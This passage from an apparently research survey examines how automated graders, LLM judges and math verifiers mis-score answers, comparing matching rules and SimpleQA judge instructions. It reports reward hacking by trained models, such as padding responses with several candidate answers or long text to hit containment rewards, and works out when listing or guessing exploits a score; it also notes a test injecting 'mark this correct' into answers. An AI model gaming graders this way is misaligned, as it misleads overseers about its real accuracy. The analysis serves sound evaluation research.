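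For mixed answers, the gap between ACTA's 43.5 per cent and GPT-4's 1 per cent is too large to be sampling error. It fits the view that ACTA's method is at fault, since GPT-4 had no scored answers to compare with. But the two graders also differ in other ways. GPT-4 saw the question, while ACTA did not. GPT-4 is also a much larger model with medical knowledge, and the paper does not say whether its prompt mentioned the rule against multiple answers. A cleaner test would give one model the same answers with and without the scored examples. The first two prompts did this, but the figures for the second are not available, so it is unclear whether the examples made GPT-4 more likely to pass a mixed answer.

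The smaller differences are also uncertain. GPT-4 passed 1 in 100 mixed answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. It was therefore not clearly better on these answers than ACTA, which passed 4.1 per cent after training on all three kinds. Eleven passes in 100 could reflect a true rate of about 6 to 19 per cent.

GPT-4 was less accurate than ACTA on real answers, marking 93 per cent correctly. The published rates imply that, per 100 answers, it passed about two wrong ones and failed about five correct ones. It sometimes failed a correct answer over a minor misspelling, and it could accept "heart disease" when the correct answer was a specific condition.

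GPT-4's explanations for its marks partly explain why it did poorly on copied words. In some cases the words gave no clue to the disease, but GPT-4 inferred the diagnosis from the question and credited the student with it. It also accepted "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension" for a question whose answer was a sleep study, though this only repeats the patient's details. ACTA could not credit a student with an inferred diagnosis, because it has no access to the question and cannot supply a diagnosis of its own.

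### Language models as short-answer graders in 2026

Recent studies have mostly measured agreement with human marks on ordinary answers. In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) compared six models with three physicians on 902 answers to 12 questions from a Paris medical school. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.90 to 0.92. Agreement with the physicians' majority mark was 0.88 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.77 to 0.79 for GPT-5, but only about 0.3 for GPT-4o, which had the same instructions and model answers. In dentistry, *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* also found a wide gap between models using the same 12-point rubric. The intraclass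 correlation with experts was 0.87 for DeepSeek-3 and 0.64 for ChatGPT-4.

High agreement of this kind is weak evidence that a grader resists gaming. ACTA's marks also agreed closely with those of human markers on real answers, yet it passed more than 40 per cent of the mixed ones. Sidali and colleagues did not test any tricks.

In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen scored 996 school science answers on five qualities, including whether the answer covers the required concepts, relates them correctly and avoids contradicting the reference answer. Answers that contradicted the reference averaged 1.27 out of 4, below the 1.57 for irrelevant ones. A grader that mainly counted shared words would probably have scored the contradictory answers higher, since they usually repeat the reference's terms.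 The models also outperformed baselines built on word overlap and length.

Turning these scores into a pass or fail produced more errors. Judging by the published figures, with a pass mark of 3, GPT passed about 10 per cent of the answers that should have failed and failed 31 per cent of those that should have passed. Qianwen was stricter, passing about 6 per cent of the first group and failing about 50 per cent of the second. Some of the wrongly passed answers were probably partly correct, since such answers counted as wrong but averaged 2.48. Zhao and Li didn't ask any judge for a single overall score, so their study can't show whether the five-part rubric helped.

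*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same collection of science questions, replacing students' answers with fixed texts such as "I don't know", the single word "solution", or an instruction to mark the answer correct. The model rejected over 90 per cent of them. In some of the failures, it accepted the word "solution" and built a justification from the reference answer, much as GPT-4 had supplied missing diagnoses from the question. The study did not test lists that include the right answer.

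They also altered real answers to see whether wording affected the marks. Paraphrases made almost no difference or helped slightly. Automatic synonym replacement did the most damage, but in the failures they examined, the new words had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so it is a poor test of sensitivity to wording alone.

Children's writing may be harder for these models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies that used the same ten school questions. GPT-style models, which generate text one piece at a time, agreed less with human markers than did models that read the whole answer in both directions, such as Sentence-BERT. Agreement was also lower on questions that depended on interpreting a text than on more factual ones. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of these effects but not their size. He found no link between how consistently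 people marked a question and how well the models did. In the Paris exams, however, four of the five questions on which the physicians disagreed most were also among the worst for the two best models. Neither result is conclusive, because Hardy's covers only ten questions and the Paris one only twelve.

The wording of the grader's instructions can matter too. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the description of the pupil from "White" to "Black", and the score fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. This is a single pair of outputs, so chance could explain the difference. Netresearch's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back* describes a broader test of eight models on 1,056 answers from a university course on the programming tool Git. It reports that changing the prompt shifted the balance between wrong answers passed and correct answers failed, but this summary of the company's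 own research gives no figures for the shift. When the models marked only the answers they were confident about, agreement with human marks reached 94 per cent, and people had to mark the remaining fifth.

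## Hedged and multiple answers in factual question answering

ACTA passed 43.5 per cent of the answers that mixed the right diagnosis with wrong ones. A language model that is unsure which of three people won a prize can likewise name all three, or it can give its best guess or say that it doesn't know. The rule for comparing responses with the reference answer determines which one scores best.

### Four matching rules

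Under exact match, a response scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives a typical version, which ignores capitalization and punctuation.

Containment is looser, because the reference answer only has to appear somewhere in the response. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *R1-Searcher* and call it cover exact match. One of their questions asks who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded, and the reference answer is "James Madison". The responses "It was James Madison" and "James Madison or James Monroe" both fail exact match but pass containment.

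Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If the response has $a$ words, the reference has $r$ words and they share $m$ words, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+r}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the response's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the response). Extra words lower the score by lowering precision. But F1 measures only word overlap, so "James Monroe" scores 0.5 against the reference "James Madison" even though it names the wrong person.

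The fourth method gives a judge the question, the reference answer, the response and written instructions. The judge can recognise a paraphrase and distinguish a name proposed in the response from one rejected there. How it grades a list of answers depends on its instructions and on how reliably it follows them.

### What a list earns

Suppose a model has three candidate answers of two words each, with no words in common. Their probabilities of being right are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, which leaves a 0.20 chance that all three are wrong. Naming only the first earns an expected score of 0.40 under every rule, if the judge makes no mistakes.

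Naming all three answers scores 0 under exact match because the response never equals the reference. Under containment, the expected score is 0.80, the chance that one of the three is right. Under F1, a list that includes the right answer shares two of its six words with the two-word reference and scores 4/8, or 0.5. The expected F1 score is therefore 0.80 × 0.5, or 0.40, the same as for the best guess.

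F1 seems to remove the advantage of listing, but a list of two does better than either. It scores 4/6 when it includes the right answer, which happens with probability 0.65, so it earns 0.43. In general, a list of $k$ candidates of equal length earns

$$\frac{2}{k+1}\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k)$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the first candidate is right, and so on. Adding a second candidate pays whenever it is more than half as likely as the first. The margin is thin, though. If the response joins the two names with "or", the extra word cuts its expected score to 0.37. Dividing the credit by the number of candidates would remove the incentive altogether, because the average of several probabilities can't exceed the largest of them.

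So far, a wrong answer has cost no more than silence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −$p$ for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $q$ of being right then earns

$$q - p\,(1-q)$$

on average, which is above zero only if $q$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$. For the best guess in the example, abstaining becomes the better choice once $p$ passes two-thirds. The table applies the same penalty to lists. Under F1, it assumes that the penalty falls only on responses that share no words with the reference.

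| Response and rule | No penalty | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 1 | $p$ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, any rule | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −5.0 |
| All three, exact match | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −9.0 |
| All three, containment | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| All three, F1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but under containment and F1 it also makes a list more attractive relative to a guess, since the list is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the guess 60 per cent. When the penalty $p$ is 1, a model scores best by saying nothing under exact match and by listing every answer it can generate under containment. Under containment, listing scores higher than saying nothing as long as $p$ is below 4.

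### How SimpleQA grades hedges and lists

Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. Question writers therefore had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", which could mean either. A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even tentatively. A response that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it counts as not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, as is a response that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too.

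The instructions therefore allow doubt about a single answer but reject additional candidates. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, a response that gives Malia and Sasha but expresses uncertainty is correct. A response that offers three possible pairs of names is incorrect, even if one pair is right. "Malia" alone is also incorrect, but the grade improves to not attempted if the response admits not knowing the other name.

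SimpleQA combines two percentages into its main score: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The F-score is their harmonic mean. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions not attempted, it equals

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

Wei and colleagues point out a loophole: a guess with at least an even chance of being right always raises this score. The formula implies a lower threshold. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator whether the guess is right or wrong, and a right guess adds 2 to the numerator, so the expected score rises whenever the chance of being right exceeds $F/2$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 35.0 per cent, would have gained from any guess with more than a 17.5 per cent chance of being right. The best guess in the earlier example, at 0.40, would be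 worth making for any model with an F-score below 80 per cent.

The scoring rule can change whether a cautious model ranks above a bold one. GPT-4o answered 38.2 per cent of the questions correctly and 60.8 per cent incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly and 36.1 per cent incorrectly and left the rest unanswered. GPT-4o had the slightly higher F-score, at 38.4 per cent. With a point for each correct answer and a penalty of 1 for each wrong one, GPT-4o would score −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude −7.2.

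A model can't exploit this loophole by listing several candidates if the judge follows its instructions, because such a list counts as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each of the three labels and disagreed with the judge on two of the 300. They did not formally study the judge's accuracy, and they don't state how many of those responses named several candidates.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

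A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with revised instructions for the judge. To find where the old instructions caused trouble, they collected responses from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random. They then read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. Some were correct answers with extra information. Others were soft refusals, such as a long reply about a television character's career that never gave the number of years the question asked for.

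Under the revised instructions, the judge grades only the part of the response that directly answers the question. If a response mentions several candidates but eventually commits to one as the most likely, the judge grades that one. If it never commits, it counts as not attempted. The example with three possible pairs of names for the Obama children is nearly unchanged in wording, but Haas and colleagues moved it from incorrect to not attempted. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is still incorrect because it asserts all three names.

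Their stated aim was to have judges consistently mark a string of guesses as not attempted, so that models gain nothing from it. Yet the new label is more lenient than the old one. Under the original instructions, a model that would otherwise have abstained risked being marked wrong if it listed candidates. Under the new ones, it loses nothing by listing them and gains whenever the judge mistakenly marks a list correct. A model that would otherwise guess can still lose by listing. In the example above, listing all three candidates would beat the best guess only if the judge wrongly accepted more than half of the lists that included the right answer.

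No known study measures how often judges do this under either set of instructions. Haas and colleagues report the share of responses that each model "hedged", but this includes every response labelled not attempted, even plain refusals. They also used the same judge for their own questions and the original ones, so comparing the two question sets doesn't show what the new instructions changed. A direct test would be fairly simple because both sets of instructions are public. Researchers could add wrong candidates to correct answers, with and without a statement of which candidate is most likely, and count how many of these responses the judge passes.

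Models hedge at such different rates that the choice of score can change their ranking. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted (54.1 and 53.8 per cent), but Claude Opus 4 left 64.5 per cent of the questions unanswered and GPT-5 only 5.4 per cent. By F-score, GPT-5 came second of 13 models with 52.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3 per cent. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, Claude Opus 4 would rise to fourth, and with a penalty of 2 it would come first.

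### Instructions in other recent benchmarks

Researchers have not settled on one way to grade multiple answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, has its judge mark "X or Y" as incorrect when a question has one right answer. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0 per cent of a sample of single-answer responses, but that figure does not isolate responses with several candidates. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter version of the SimpleQA instructions. Contradictory answers and added false claims count as "incorrect", and answers too vague to make a claim count as "not attempted". An unranked "X or Y" could arguably fall under either label.

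Other instructions leave more room for lists. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) must accept a response that conveys the same meaning as any of the reference answers, even if it is longer or contains additional explanation. Its prompt has no rule about competing candidates. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is broader still and counts a response as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the right answer. A list of three names could count as covering the right one, and under that reading the judge would grade much like a containment check. The same prompt tells the judge to ignore expressions of doubt, so it might not penalize a response that says its list is only a set of guesses.

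Judges can also apply the label for unattempted questions too broadly. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that the judge often gave this label to irrelevant answers, false refusals and garbled text that should have counted as incorrect. On one model's output, the judge and human experts agreed on 75.27 per cent of the decisions between the two labels. Adding examples of these failures to the judge's instructions raised agreement to 97.58 per cent.

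*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth label, "unknown", for when the judge can't tell whether the response agrees with the reference. It averages three grades for each response and uses plain accuracy as its main measure. The paper acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy under that measure, whereas accuracy on attempted questions rewards hedging. A model could maximise the second measure by answering only the few questions it was sure of.

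### Models trained against a matching rule

The calculations above assume a model that chooses its response to maximise the score. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to do this without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts, comparing exact match, containment and F1 as rewards. The model trained with containment often wrote long responses that included the right answer among extraneous material. The containment reward was 1 for a match and −1 for a miss, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 in the table above, except that abstaining also scored −1.

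Song and colleagues' test results suggest the habit had limited consequences. Subtracting the exact-match score from the containment score gives the share of responses that contained the reference answer along with something else. Averaged over three test sets, this share was 9.0 per cent for the policy trained on containment and 7.6 per cent for the one trained on F1. The extra text could be explanation or rival answers, and they don't separate the two. They also tightened the format rules to allow only a short final answer, which may have prevented some lists of answers.

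A policy cannot earn an exact-match reward by listing several answers, but training on exact match produced the worst policy in that comparison. That policy averaged 39.7 per cent when measured by containment, against 59.5 for the policy trained on containment and 60.6 for the one trained on F1. It was only about 3 points behind them on one test set, but it scored below 30 per cent on each of the other two, where they scored above 50. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions.

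Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *ZeroSearch* that their policy gamed the reward in preliminary runs by writing excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. They switched to F1 as the reward, but they give no figures. They blame exact match, but a long answer would earn nothing under the strict definition they use for testing, so the reward in the early runs may have been closer to containment.

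Models have also learned to offer several answers at once outside factual question answering. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model trained to name the emotions in a video wrote long strings of emotion words, because each extra word raised the chance of a match. The researchers added length penalties, including one that divides the length of the reference by the length of the prediction, which works like dividing the credit by the number of candidates. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrote search queries for a video service learned to add clauses naming several things the user might want. The model that scored the results had a mild bias towards shared words, so the broader queries scored slightly higher.

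*LongTraceRL* (2026) found a related problem with rubrics in training on long documents. When wrong answers could also earn the rubric part of the reward, the total reward rose, but the average test score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The researchers attribute this to a policy that listed names resembling the expected ones instead of working out the answer. Giving the rubric reward only to correct answers avoided the drop. None of these papers counts how many responses gave several final answers, so they show that the incentive can shape training but not how common the behaviour is.

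### Honest doubt and padded lists

Some responses give several possible answers because the model is uncertain, and others express doubt about a single answer. A grader that penalised all such responses would also penalise models for being honest about their uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 40 per cent of the answers it gives with 40 per cent confidence are correct.

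*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges penalise a single answer for expressing doubt. The researchers made versions of 2,000 answers to factual questions, adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the substance. Judges saw the question, the reference answer and one version, and marked that version correct or incorrect. The table covers the 1,000 answers written by GPT-4. People had judged 844 of these correct and 156 incorrect.

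| Judge | Correct answers passed, plain | Correct answers passed, with doubt | Wrong answers passed, plain | Wrong answers passed, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |

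When answers included expressions of doubt, four of the five judges became stricter with both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's false negative rate rose from 7.3 to 26.3 per cent. Human judges' accuracy on a sample of 100 answers stayed almost the same, at 87.3 per cent for the plain versions and 87.0 per cent for the doubtful ones. The effect also varied with the answers, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell by only 6.6 percentage points on correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

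The reference answer is probably not the cause, because GPT-4o showed a similar bias without one. In another part of the study, judges had no reference and chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o picked the right one 93.3 per cent of the time when both were plain, and 88.3 per cent when only the right one expressed doubt. The tasks differ, so the size of this drop can't be compared with the earlier ones. All five judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

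If a judge follows SimpleQA's instructions, a single answer gets the same grade whether or not the model sounds certain. The grades therefore don't reflect calibration, which Wei and colleagues measured separately by asking models for a best guess and a confidence percentage. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated how often they were right.

Responses that give several candidate answers are harder to grade fairly. In the earlier example, the most informative response would give all three names with their probabilities. The original SimpleQA instructions would probably count it as incorrect even if the first name were right, because the others contradict the reference. Under SimpleQA Verified, the judge would grade the first name, since the response identifies it as the most likely. The expected score would be 0.40, so mentioning the alternatives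 would not lower a calibrated model's expected score.

Even under the revised rule, a model that finds two candidates equally likely gets no credit for saying so. If it instead picks one arbitrarily and presents it as the likelier answer, it will be right half the time, provided no third candidate is possible. Narrowing the options to two may also be useful to someone who can check both, but neither version of SimpleQA gives partial credit for it.

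*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by splitting the response before grading it. A language model extracts the final committed answer, the stated confidence and any decision to abstain, and the judge compares only the answer with the reference. Researchers can then study confidence separately from correctness. The method still requires the response to have one final answer, and the wording of an unranked list doesn't show whether the model is unsure which candidate is correct or is padding its answer.

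Asking a model the same question repeatedly could help to distinguish a padded list of answers from one that reflects real uncertainty. Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be right. If a model lists three names but gives the same one in 95 of 100 separate attempts, the other two are probably padding. If its separate answers are spread across all three, the list fairly represents its uncertainty.

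## Correct answers rejected because they differ from the reference

A list of guesses can pass because one item matches the reference answer. Graders also fail correct answers because they are written differently from the reference. The second error is easiest to measure in mathematics, where a proof can show that two answers are equal even if they look nothing alike.

### How a program checks a mathematical answer

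Developers usually check mathematical answers with a rule-based verifier, a program of hand-written rules. It extracts the final answer, which the prompt typically tells the model to put in a box, and removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces. It then compares the result with the reference character by character, as a number, or with algebra software that tests whether two expressions are equal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compares several of these programs, warns that parsing the reference answer can also introduce errors by changing the expression.

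*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which an exact-match verifier rejected a correct answer because it was a decimal and the reference was a fraction. The question asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has a one-in-five chance. The reference answer is 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal.

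Converting both answers to numbers solves that case, but many decimals are only approximate. If the reference is 600/7 and the response is 85.71, the program needs a tolerance. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that allows a relative difference of 1 in 10,000, which is enough to accept 85.71. It also accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin found that it rejected every whole-number answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

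*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a case where the reference gives an interval as $(-\infty, -5)$ and the response gives it as $k < -5$. Both describe all the numbers below −5, but a program can't match them unless someone has written a rule for converting one notation into the other. Such a rule also needs context, because $(1, 2)$ can mean the numbers between 1 and 2 or a single point on a graph.

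A simple comparison rejects a correct set if its elements are listed in a different order from the reference. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the reference is (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5), and the response gives the same four pairs as (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5). An item-by-item comparison fails at the first pair. Sorting all the numbers before comparing them would fix this, but it would also accept (3,6) in place of (6,3), which is a different pair.

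Trivial differences in formatting cause many rejections. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, even though Xin scored each one only on the forms it is supposed to handle. Two of them were settings of the same program, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9 per cent of cases. With Math-Verify's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the figures don't show how many real responses each verifier would reject.

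### How often verifiers reject correct answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured false negative rates on real responses. Several models answered 1,000 questions sampled from each of four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o judged which responses agreed with the reference, and its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the false negative rates of three common verifiers on responses from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last row comes from a separate test on general science questions.

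| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

Huang and colleagues' headline figure, that rule-based verifiers reject 14 per cent of correct answers, is the average for one verifier, Verl, on the four mathematical datasets. Verl mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers can interpret mathematical notation, and they reject 7 to 8 per cent of correct answers on average. All three were almost always right when they accepted an answer.

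Xu and colleagues report a much larger number, but it is a share of the rejected responses rather than of the correct ones. They had a smaller DeepSeek model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and checked them with another rule-based program, Prime Verifier. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of the 226,000 rejected responses, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents this as a share of all responses. The false negative rate must be much lower. There were about a million responses in total, so if Prime Verifier rightly accepted most of the others, it rejected roughly 10 per cent of the correct ones, which is in line with Huang and colleagues' results.

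The most common cause of these rejections in Xu and colleagues' data was ordinary language in the response or the reference, such as "odd" where the reference had "Any odd number of participants". Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation. This helps explain the high rates in science, where answers are less often a bare number.

### What rejected answers do to training

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a hard question and two are correct. If the verifier rejects both, all eight rewards are 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization learns only from reward differences within the group, so the question has no effect on training. If the verifier rejects only one of the two, training makes the accepted response more likely and the rejected one less likely, along with the six wrong responses.

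An awkwardly written reference tends to raise the risk of rejection for every correct response to that question, so a verifier is more likely to reject all of them than it would be if rejections were random. With random rejections and a false negative rate of 14 per cent, it would reject both of two correct responses only about 2 per cent of the time. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight responses to the same question, though they caution that the question's difficulty may explain part of it. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 hard questions, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50 per cent of the questions early in training. Language models checking the same responses found none for 35 per cent.

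Gupta and Joshi also explain why training can succeed despite many errors. If a verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the average reward for correct responses exceeds the average for wrong ones by

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

A verifier that never passes a wrong answer but rejects 14 per cent of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.86. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, but by a smaller margin, so random errors of this size mostly slow learning. Format-based rejections, however, are systematic, and a policy can learn to avoid them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Part of the rise in reward during training can therefore come from the policy learning which format the verifier accepts.

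False negatives also make up a larger share of errors as the policy improves, even if the verifier rejects the same fraction of correct answers, because only correct answers can be wrongly rejected. If a verifier rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a policy that is right 20 per cent of the time gets the wrong reward on 2 per cent of its responses, and about 1 in 40 rejections is a mistake. When the policy is right 90 per cent of the time, it gets the wrong reward on 9 per cent of its responses, and nearly half of the rejections are mistakes.

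Graders may also reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, about 8 per cent for the two DeepSeek reasoning models. They suggest that the questions only strong models can solve tend to have complicated answers. Xu and colleagues report that, by the end of training, about half the questions had had at least one correct response rejected, and they attribute the increase to the policy trying more varied formats. But this count is cumulative, so it could rise even if the policy's answers didn't become harder to check. Xu and colleagues also found that the share of usable questions differed less between Prime Verifier and the language models later in training.

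Both groups had a small language model recheck every response that the rules rejected, to test whether recovering these answers produces a better policy. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, rechecking raised the average score on six mathematical benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent, but training took 25.7 per cent longer. In science, where Math-Verify rejects about half of all correct answers, a different second verifier raised the score on a set of graduate-level questions from 41.4 to 45.0 per cent.

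Xu and colleagues trained their own second verifier, TinyV, which added only 6 per cent to training time. With it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.7 per cent on a set of 250 questions with hard-to-check answers, up from 58.6. The average on the other three benchmarks barely changed (49.5 to 49.7 per cent). The experiment may overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose training questions on which false negatives had occurred, which gave TinyV more to correct than usual. It may also understate the benefit, because they used Prime Verifier to mark those three benchmarks, so a policy that had learned to write correct answers in other forms could still lose marks.

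### Judges that compare a response with a reference

A language model can recognise that $\pi/4$ and 45° are the same angle without a special rule. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models used as judges compare responses with reference answers. Its main set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so a judge that rejected every response would score 50 per cent. At least two people labelled each response. The table shows the accuracy of one rule-based program, three general models and CompassVerifier, a model trained for this task.

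| Grader | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% |

Math-Verify was built for mathematics, and its score on text answers is close to what it would get by rejecting all of them. Assuming it passed no wrong answers, it recognised about 71 per cent of the correct numbers but only 3 per cent of the correct text answers. The larger judges did far better on every type of answer, but the small Llama model did worse than Math-Verify on numbers and expressions.

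Judges made some of the same mistakes as the rules. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct list of values because its order differed from the reference, or a correct expression because it was unsimplified. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 87.1 per cent on answers with several values and 78.1 per cent on equations. A judge may therefore anchor on the reference's wording even when it could recognise that the answers are equivalent. When the reference includes a worked solution, a judge may also mark down a response for using a different method, an error known as solution fixation.

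On harder cases, judges often erred by accepting wrong answers. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 responses on which five judges had split three to two, and people found 709 of them wrong. A grader that rejected every response would therefore score 70.9 per cent. GPT-4o scored 72.6 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B only 54.7 per cent. Llama made 453 errors, and since only 291 responses were correct, it must have accepted at least 162 wrong answers. Llama was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the set, which put it at a disadvantage that GPT-4o did not have. The best graders, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, scored 87.9 per cent.

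A language-model judge can also reject more correct answers and accept more wrong ones than a rule-based checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compared the two on 500 answers from a Qwen math model. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one with an empty answer box.

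According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers trained for the task tend to be more accurate than general models but still miss valid variants. A learned verifier can also err towards rejection. In a test of one model in their survey, AceMath-7B-RM, it accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. That is a higher share of correct answers than any of the three rule-based programs rejected on Huang and colleagues' mathematical datasets.

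### Human raters and reference translations

No program can prove that two translations of a sentence are equivalent, so researchers have often asked people to compare machine translations with a human reference translation. In principle, a person can recognise the same meaning in different words. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested whether the choice of reference affects people's marks.

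Twenty native English speakers marked 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences without seeing the Chinese. Professional translators had produced four English references for each sentence.

These raters worked in four groups of five, and each group compared the same translations with a different reference. They marked how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

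The groups' average marks were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average of 3.4, while those whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. Raters also agreed less with one another when they had different references (weighted kappa of 0.330) than when they had the same one (0.373).

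The results are less clear evidence that raters rewarded similarity to the reference. The most generous group used the reference that was least similar to the translations, as measured by BLEU, which scores word overlap. Each group also had only five raters, so some of the difference in average scores may reflect how strict those raters were. Some low marks were arguably correct. Another reference for the same sentence was "However, not everything is up to you to decide", which makes a weaker claim than the machine translation. Raters who marked the translation down for this difference were following their instructions, and the mistake was using that reference in place of the original.

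Fomicheva and Specia also chose the sentences whose similarity to the four references varied most, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary text. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, so the 2016 experiment should not be treated as conclusive. It does suggest that people anchor on references too.

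### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is better normalisation. Ignoring a final full stop carries almost no risk, but looser rules about order or rounding let some wrong answers through, as the tolerance that accepted 10,001 did.

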